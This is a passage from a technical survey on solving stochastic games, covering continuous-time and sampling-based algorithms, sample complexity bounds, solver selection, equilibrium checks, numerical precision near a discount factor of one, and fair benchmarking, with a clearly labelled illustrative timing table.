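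- **New starting points.** Doraszelski and Judd give the example of a change in antitrust policy, after which the industry may start outside the new recurrent set. The user then has to restart the algorithm from that state.
- **Threats.** In models of collusion, firms cooperate because they fear a price war that never happens. The simulation does not visit the price war, so the algorithm has to be modified to sample it.

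The output is therefore an equilibrium for play that starts in the recurrent set, whereas a stationary equilibrium must hold from every state. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge, although Pakes and McGuire report that it always did. If play visits every state regularly, as in some advertising models, restricting the updates saves no memory.

### Letting one firm move at a time

Doraszelski and Judd keep all the states but shorten the sum over next states by modelling time as continuous. Each firm's quality changes at random moments. If the changes are independent, the probability that two firms change within a short interval is proportional to the square of the interval's length, so simultaneous changes can be ignored. The sum then includes only states that differ from the current one in a single firm's quality.

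If each firm can move to K levels per period, counting its current one, the sum has Kᴺ terms in discrete time and only (K − 1)N in continuous time. For K = 3, this reduces 243 terms to 10 with five firms, and 4,782,969 to 28 with 14 firms. The value of a state to a firm becomes

V(s) = (π(s) + Σ φₖ V(sₖ)) / (ρ + Σ φₖ),

where π(s) is the firm's profit per unit of time, φₖ is the rate at which change k occurs, sₖ is the state it leads to, and ρ = −ln γ is the discount rate for periods of length one. The firms still choose their investments simultaneously, and these choices affect the rates.

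The table gives Doraszelski and Judd's times on a 1.6 GHz laptop for a quality ladder with nine levels, interchangeable firms and γ = 0.925. The discrete-time totals for the largest games are estimates, calculated as the measured time per sweep multiplied by 119 sweeps.

| Firms | States | Discrete time | Continuous time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 165 | 0.09 s | 0.05 s | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3,003 | 39 s | 3 s | 12 |
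| 8 | 12,870 | 27 min | 21 s | 75 |
| 10 | 43,758 | 15 h | 1 min 46 s | 524 |
| 12 | 125,970 | 17 days | 6 min | 3,977 |
| 14 | 319,770 | 417 days | 20 min | 29,734 |

For the example with five firms and 18 levels, a full sweep took about 1.1 seconds in discrete time and 0.07 seconds in continuous time. Part of the speedup comes from storing the memory location of every next state in advance, which is practical only when there are few next states.

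Continuous time needs more sweeps than discrete time because the value of a state depends on the next change instead of the next period. With many firms, the next change comes soon and is discounted little. At γ = 0.925, reaching an error of 10⁻⁴ with three firms took 118 sweeps in discrete time and 212 in continuous time. With nine firms, it took 119 and 404. At γ = 0.995, where the effective horizon is 15 times as long, the nine-firm game needed 2,003 sweeps in discrete time and 10,148 in continuous time.

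Long runs like these also make it easy to stop too early. With 12 firms and γ = 0.995, stopping when the values and strategies changed by less than 10⁻⁴ left an error of 0.116. Doraszelski and Judd instead estimate the factor θ by which each sweep shrinks the changes, and stop when the last change is below (1 − θ) times the target error. This rule tripled the number of sweeps and reduced the error to 0.00007. The rule only estimates the error, since neither version of the algorithm is guaranteed to converge, and both sometimes failed on other models.

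The continuous-time game also has different equilibria from the discrete-time game. With two firms at quality levels 1 and 9, the weaker firm invests 0.09 in discrete time and 0.58 in continuous time, where it can catch up without waiting a full period for each level. Neither version is always more realistic. At a real interest rate of 2%, γ = 0.925 implies periods of almost four years, which is a long time for a firm to wait. Continuous time, however, is less suitable for industries that follow the calendar, such as car makers that launch new models every autumn.

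Doraszelski and Judd report that continuous time gives speedups of 12 with six firms and 524 with ten, and they compare these with speedups of roughly 2 and 250 from Pakes and McGuire's simulation. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in details such as entry and exit. But continuous time gives values for every state, so it seems the better first choice if the full list of states fits in memory. If the list does not fit, one can combine the two methods by simulating the continuous-time game.

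### Planning from the current state

Sampling is also possible without restricting attention to states that play visits. Suppose the user has a simulator, also called a generative model, which draws a next state for any state and joint action. Kearns and colleagues use one to choose strategies only for the state that play has reached:

1. For each joint action, draw m next states.
2. For each of these, call the same procedure with one round fewer to go, and average the values it returns.
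3. Build the stage game from these averages, and pick one of its Nash equilibria with a fixed selection rule.

This method runs backward induction on a random sample of future states. The number of samples m depends on the horizon T, the number of actions and the error, but not on the number of states, so the work per decision is the same for a game with 100 states as for one the size of Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

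The work grows exponentially with the horizon, however. For two players with three actions each and only ten samples per joint action, looking five rounds ahead takes 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, simulated transitions. Looking ahead the 66 rounds that backward induction needed at γ = 0.9 would take about 10¹²⁹. The proven guarantee also requires far more samples. If payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, ensuring that no player can gain more than 0.1 per round over five rounds takes about 7.8 million samples per joint action, ignoring constants. The method is therefore practical only for short horizons and without its formal guarantee.

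The players also have to use the same random samples. Otherwise the selection rule may pick a different equilibrium for each of them, and the resulting strategies need not be good responses to each other.

### Sampling every state in turn-based games

For longer horizons, it is cheaper to sample every state and reuse the results. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, do this for turn-based zero-sum games. Their algorithm is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from sampled transitions. It finds ε-optimal strategies with high probability from about

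(1 − γ)⁻³ ε⁻²

samples per state–action pair, ignoring logarithmic factors, for payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε below 1. The running time is nearly proportional to the number of samples. No algorithm can do substantially better, because even one-player problems need this many samples in the worst case.

The number of samples n grows with the cube of the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) because the random fluctuations in each round average only about √H. The total payoff of a run cannot vary by more than H, and independent fluctuations of about √H in each of H rounds already add up to H. Averaging n samples therefore leaves an error of about √(H/n) per round, or H^1.5/√n over the horizon, so reaching accuracy ε takes about H³/ε² samples. A cruder estimate that uses only the fact that values can be as large as H gives an error of about H/√n per round, or H²/√n over the horizon, and so requires about H⁴/ε²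 samples.

The table shows the bound for ε = 0.1 in a game with 100 states and three actions per state, without constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of multiplications value iteration needs to compute the values to the same accuracy, given the transition probabilities.

| γ | Samples per pair | Samples in total | Value iteration, multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 30 million | 1.3 million |
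| 0.99 | 100 million | 30 billion | 21 million |

The tenfold longer horizon requires a thousand times as many samples for the same absolute error. If the error is allowed to grow with the values, for example from 0.05 to 0.5, the number of samples rises only tenfold, from 400,000 to 4 million per pair.

Sampling is thus a poor substitute for known probabilities in a small game. If one sample takes as long as one multiplication, sampling saves work only when an action can lead to more than about 2,300 next states at γ = 0.9, or 145,000 at γ = 0.99. It is much more useful when the transition probabilities are available only through a simulator. The algorithm still has to sample every state, so the total number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states.

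### Simultaneous moves and the number of joint actions

When both players move at once, the simplest approach is to estimate the transition probabilities for every joint action and solve the resulting game. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove that about (1 − γ)⁻³ε⁻² samples per state and joint action are enough for discounted zero-sum games. With S states and A actions per player, the total number of samples is proportional to S·A². This is essentially optimal if the payoffs become known only after sampling, since any joint action might then matter. If the payoffs are known in advance, the proven lower bound is proportional to only S·A.

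With more players, the number of joint actions makes this approach impractical. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, November 2026) presents an alternative for games that last H rounds. The algorithm, Q-FTRL from 2022, adapts its sampling to what each player needs to learn about their own actions instead of sampling all joint actions equally. The total number of samples is about H⁴S/ε² times the sum, rather than the product, of the players' action counts. The fourth power appears because the transition probabilities may differ in every round.

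For ten players with three actions each, the product of the action counts is 59,049 and their sum is 30. Q-FTRL therefore needs about 2,000 times fewer samples than estimating the whole game, ignoring constants and logarithms. In two-player zero-sum games it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues show that its sample size is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In general-sum games it finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. Estimating the whole game provides enough data to find a Nash equilibrium for these games, but computing one from that data is PPAD-hard.

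The lower bound for many players depends on the largest action count (3 in the example) rather than the sum of the action counts. Chen and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm can match this bound. V-learning, an older method, works without a simulator and needs a number of samples that depends only on the largest action count, but that number grows faster with the horizon.

Without a simulator, players can learn about a state only by reaching it, and the best possible dependence on the horizon is still unknown. Memory can also become a problem. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that Nash-VI, which estimates the transition probabilities of two-player zero-sum games, needs memory proportional to S²·A²·H. With 26,334 states (S), three actions per player (A) and ten rounds (H), that is about 62 billion numbers.

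## Choosing a solver, checking its answer and timing it

If a game's states fit in memory, the choice of solver depends mainly on whether the game is zero-sum and whether the players move simultaneously. The number of states, the discount factor and the required accuracy narrow the choice further. Some of the fastest solvers can fail without an error message, so every answer needs a check that does not depend on how the solver found it.

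### A first solver and a fallback

The table gives a reason for each choice after the colon. The size limits are rough and assume an ordinary computer.

| Game | First solver | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One player | Policy iteration: exact, usually after a few steps | Linear program: polynomial time at any γ |
| Zero-sum, turn-based | Strategy iteration: exact after finitely many steps | The same with γ raised in stages: the best actions often settle early |
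| Zero-sum, one player controls the transitions | One linear program: exact at any γ | Safeguarded Newton: smaller systems if the program is too large |
| Zero-sum, simultaneous, up to a few thousand states | Safeguarded Newton: few steps even at high γ | Value iteration: no large linear system |
| Zero-sum, simultaneous, larger and sparse | Value iteration: cheap sweeps | Newton with approximate linear solves: fewer sweeps if γ is above 0.99 |
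| Zero-sum, simultaneous, about five states, γ extremely close to 1 | Oliu-Barton's bisection: work depends on the digits of γ, not the horizon | Safeguarded Newton with extra digits: copes with more states |
| General-sum, play never returns to a state | Backward induction over states: one stage game at a time | Path-following on the whole game: no ordering of states needed |
| General-sum, up to about ten states | PATH: several times as fast when it works | Path-following: solved the games on which PATH failed |
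| General-sum, up to a few hundred states with two players | Quantal-response path: converges for every finite game | Logarithmic tracing: a new prior gives a new path |
| General-sum, thousands of states | Damped best-response iteration: cheap steps | Constrained optimisation from the last iterate: converges from a good enough start |
| Players accept a referee and changing strategies | Linear programs by backward induction: polynomial time | Decentralised learning: no list of joint actions |

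"Safeguarded Newton" refers to the residual conditioned policy iteration of Badger and colleagues. With four or five players, path-following is limited to tens of states rather than hundreds, unless each player has only two actions.

The required accuracy affects running time most for value iteration. Each extra decimal digit can take about 2.3/(1 − γ) sweeps, or about 2,300 at γ = 0.999, while Newton's method often needs only one more step. Oliu-Barton proves that the bisection method's running time is polynomial in log M, where M is a whole number that makes (1 − γ)M whole. For γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, M is a billion, so log₂ M is only about 30.

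With a referee, backward induction finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily the one with the highest total payoff. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) addresses the harder problem of finding that one in games without a last round.

### The check that every answer must pass

Because their algorithm may not converge, Pakes and McGuire use a stopping rule that tests whether it has. The same approach works for any solver:

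1. Take the strategies exactly as the players will use them, after any rounding.
2. Compute every player's values under these strategies by solving the linear system from the first section.
3. For each player, average the payoffs and transition probabilities over the other players' mixes. The result is an MDP.
4. Solve this MDP by policy iteration to find the player's best response.
5. Record the largest difference between the best-response values and the values from step 2, over all players and states.

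This difference is the most that any player can gain by deviating, even to a history-dependent strategy. History-dependent strategies can't gain more because an MDP always has an optimal stationary strategy, as *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (2016) notes when it restricts the definition of equilibrium to stationary deviations.

The check takes much less computation than finding an equilibrium. For 100 states and three players with three actions each, the averaging takes about 810,000 multiplications. If each MDP needs five linear solves, the solves add about 5 million more, so the whole check takes about 1% of the work of one path-following step.

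The check can contain a bug, so it is worth testing on a profile with a known answer. If both players always keep in the two-state "keep" and "send" game at γ = 3/4, the check must return 5. *Available algorithms*, in the documentation for the free game library OpenSpiel, lists the library's best-response calculator as thoroughly tested. OpenSpiel represents games as finite trees, so comparing results with it requires a version of the game with a last round.

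### What a one-round check guarantees

A faster check tests only one-round deviations, without solving the MDPs. For each player, state and action, it subtracts the state's current value from the action's expected payoff in the stage game. If no difference exceeds ε, no deviation of any kind can gain more than ε/(1 − γ).

The proof adds an allowance of ε to each round of Sorin's argument from the first section. If player i deviates in any way and receives rₜ in round t, where the state has the old value V(sₜ), then

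E[rₜ] + γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)] ≤ E[V(sₜ)] + ε.

As before, multiplying by γᵗ and adding up all rounds cancels every value term except V(s₀). The allowances add up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so the deviator's total exceeds the old value by at most that much.

At γ = 0.999, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in the one-round check therefore guarantees only 10⁻³ for the whole game, and guaranteeing 10⁻⁶ would take a one-round tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The bound is tight because if play never leaves a state and the player gives up ε in every round, the total loss is exactly ε/(1 − γ). Feng and Guo add up discounted inequalities in the same way for games whose discount factor varies with the state.

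The largest one-round gain is also a lower limit on the true gain, because a player who can gain g once can gain at least g in the whole game. In the "keep" and "send" game, rounding the equilibrium probabilities to 0.7 and 0.4 gives a largest one-round gain of 0.028, so the true gain is between 0.028 and 0.112. Solving the MDPs gives 0.057, but this step is unnecessary if the upper limit is already small enough.

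### Signs of failure

A solver that cycles often stops only because it reaches its iteration limit, and some programs then return the last strategies as if they were a solution. Reaching the limit should count as a failure. To find a cycle, users can compare the latest strategies with those from 2, 3, 4 and more steps earlier, and plot the largest one-round gain after each step. In a successful run, this gain eventually falls towards zero, though not always steadily.

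Damping can hide a cycle by making every change small. If each step covers a fraction α = 0.01 of the way to the best response, a change of 10⁻⁴ means the best response is still 0.01 away. A stopping test should therefore divide the change by α. If α shrinks towards zero, the changes shrink too, even if the strategies are not approaching an equilibrium.

Even without damping, a small change in the last iteration does not guarantee a small error when γ is high. The version of Shapley's algorithm in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) stops based only on the size of this change, so its users should apply the stricter stopping rule for value iteration.

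Another warning sign is that the solver returns a very different equilibrium after a small change in the data. If no payoff changes by more than η, the total discounted payoff from any strategy changes by at most η/(1 − γ), so the largest gain from deviating from the old profile rises by at most 2η/(1 − γ). The old profile is therefore still an approximate equilibrium of the new game. If the check confirms this, both answers are valid and the solver has only switched between them. An analyst predicting the effect of a policy should then report both, because the difference between them may have nothing to do with the policy.

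Errors in the transition probabilities matter more. If payoffs lie between 0 and R and an error moves a share η of the probability to the wrong next states, a total can change by up to γηR/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.999, misplacing one millionth of the probability can change a total by almost R, so computing the total to six decimal places makes little sense if the probabilities are accurate only to six digits.

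### Rounding errors near γ = 1

The values solve a linear system with matrix I − γP. Its inverse is the series I + γP + γ²P² + …, which Eibelshäuser and colleagues use to prove that such a matrix is invertible. Every row of the inverse sums to 1/(1 − γ), so an error on the right-hand side can grow by that factor. The condition number, which measures how much relative errors can grow, is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

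At γ = 0.999 this is about 2,000, which is harmless in 16-digit arithmetic. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹ it is about 2 billion, and the relative error can reach 2 × 10⁻⁷. With payoffs up to 1, the values can be as large as a billion, so the absolute error can be about 200. An error that large may reverse the ranking of two actions whose values differ by one round's payoff.

If the profile leads play into a single group of recurring states, the solution is to compute differences between values. Choose a reference state s₀, and let h(s) = V(s) − V(s₀) and g = (1 − γ)V(s₀). The equations for the values become

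h(s) + g = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) h(s′), with h(s₀) = 0.

The unknowns now stay moderate in size as γ approaches one, and the differences are enough to compare actions. The program should store 1 − γ separately, because subtracting a rounded γ from 1 loses digits. If play can settle in separate groups of states, the differences between groups can still grow with the horizon, so higher-precision arithmetic is safer.

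### Raising γ in stages

Solving a game at a moderate discount factor first can make it easier to solve at a high one:

1. Solve the game at a discount factor such as 0.9 and check the answer.
2. Lengthen the horizon by a factor of two or three.
3. Keep the strategies and recompute their values at the new γ with one linear solve.
4. Restart the solver from these strategies and values, and check the new answer.
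5. If the solver fails, return to the last solved game and lengthen the horizon by less.

Step 3 matters because the values grow with the horizon even if the best strategies hardly change. In the two-state zero-sum game where state 2 pays 1 in every round, the states are worth 9.363 and 10 at γ = 0.9, and 99.132 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Suppose that, instead of doing the linear solve, we multiply the old values by ten, the ratio of the horizons, and start value iteration from there. State 2 is then exact, and three sweeps bring state 1 to within 0.13 of its value. If we start from zero, it takes about 660 sweeps to bring state 2 that close. Starting from the old values without rescaling them reduces that number by only about ten.

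In zero-sum games the value is unique, so the stages affect only the running time, but in general-sum games they also help determine which equilibrium the solver finds. The "keep" and "send" game is an easy case because its equilibrium hardly moves as γ approaches one. In other games the path may turn back as γ rises, and the solver then has to measure progress by arc length along it, as path-following solvers do.

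Newton's method, PATH and best-response iteration can start directly from a good guess, such as a previous solution. The quantal-response path can't, because it always starts with equal probabilities. Other paths that begin with an artificial game may not benefit from a good guess either, since they can move far from the previous solution before reaching a new one.

### Timing a solver fairly

A published running time depends as much on the accuracy as on the solver. Hansen and Nie point out that the range of the payoffs matters once ε is a specific number. Normalisation matters too. At γ = 0.999, a tolerance of 0.001 in their normalised units is a tolerance of 1 in the unnormalised total. A fair comparison therefore scales single-round payoffs to a common range, sets one limit on the total gain from deviating, and applies the same check to every solver's answer.

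It should also record the number of steps separately from the time per step. Dang and colleagues report both for their interior-point method, with these averages for games with two states, five actions and no payoffs set to zero:

| Players | Seconds | Steps | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1,987 | 13 |
| 4 | 65 | 1,256 | 52 |
| 5 | 85 | 574 | 148 |

Going from two players to five made each step take almost 12 times as long, but the total time was only 3.4 times as long because the solver took fewer steps. The number of steps may not keep falling in larger games.

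Random games have been the usual test since at least *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Dynamic Games* (1985). They are easy to generate, but they can hide the difficulty of long horizons. If every joint action can lead to almost every state, the next state's expected value is an average over many states and hardly depends on the action. With 100 states, this average typically varies between actions by only about a tenth as much as the values vary between states. Even the games with rounded data from Eibelshäuser and colleagues are nearly dense, because the 2S random draws for each joint action reach about 86% of the S states. A study also needs structured games, in which today's action can affect payoffs for many rounds.

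Running times vary so much that averages over few runs and comparisons over a narrow range of game sizes are unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as it nearly does in many of Eibelshäuser and colleagues' tests, the standard error of the average is 32% of the mean with ten runs and 10% with 100. In Dang and colleagues' largest three-player games, with eight actions, the average time fell from 4,137 seconds at seven states to 3,117 at eight, but this doesn't show that adding states makes a game easier.

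### A study in full

The next table shows how the running time of sGameSolver's quantal-response path grows. The baseline is a game with 20 states, two players, three actions and γ = 0.9, and each row changes only one of these quantities.

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| States | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 |
| Players | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Actions | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Effective horizon | 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 |

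That makes 16 settings. Half of the games have random payoffs and dense random transitions. In the other half, the players share a fish stock, whose size is the state, and each player chooses how much to catch. A player's payoff rises with the catch and the stock. The stock changes by at most one level per round and is more likely to fall after a large total catch. This design lets the numbers of states and players vary separately, unlike a quality ladder, where each added firm multiplies the number of states.

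The study has 1,600 runs, with 50 games per setting and type. Games for different horizons share payoffs and transitions, so differences between games do not distort the comparison across horizons. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and an answer counts as correct if no player can gain more than 0.01 in total. If the check finds a larger gain, the solver continues with a tighter tolerance, and the extra time counts toward the running time. Each run uses one processor core and has a limit of one hour. Path recording stays off because, according to sGameSolver's documentation, it slows the solver slightly and uses some memory.

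The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. They are geometric means, so multiplying the number of steps by the time per step gives the total time.

| States | Steps | Seconds per step | Total seconds | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 50 of 50 |
| 40 | 180 | 0.015 | 2.7 | 50 of 50 |
| 80 | 210 | 0.085 | 17.9 | 50 of 50 |
| 160 | 250 | 0.62 | 155 | 50 of 50 |
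| 320 | 300 | 4.9 | 1,470 | 46 of 50 |

If time grows as a power of the number of states S, the logarithm of time is linear in log S, and the slope is the power. Least squares gives a slope of 0.25 for the number of steps and 2.59 for the time per step, which add up to 2.84 for the total time. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the total time by about 7.

The line is unreliable for larger games. The time per step grew less than fourfold at the first doubling but eightfold at the last, as expected once elimination takes up most of the time. For 640 states the line predicts about 8,400 seconds, but if the time grows by the same factor as at the last doubling, it will be about 13,900. The average counts the four unsolved games as taking one hour, the time limit, so the true average for 320 states is higher than the measured one. Leaving these games out would make the solver look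 faster at the size where it starts to fail.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, n, so it makes sense to plot the logarithm of the time against n itself. The slope then gives the factor by which the time grows with each added player. For the horizon, suppose the solver takes 150, 195 and 240 steps at horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000. Adding 45 steps per tenfold increase fits these figures exactly, but a curve proportional to the horizon to the power of about 0.1 fits them almost as well. The two curves give 375 and about 490 steps at a horizon of one million, so only a test at much longer horizons can show which is better.

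Publishing the result of every run lets others fit different curves to the timings. Eibelshäuser and colleagues published theirs, along with a command that repeats the runs. The runs took about two weeks on their computer for each of the two sets of games.
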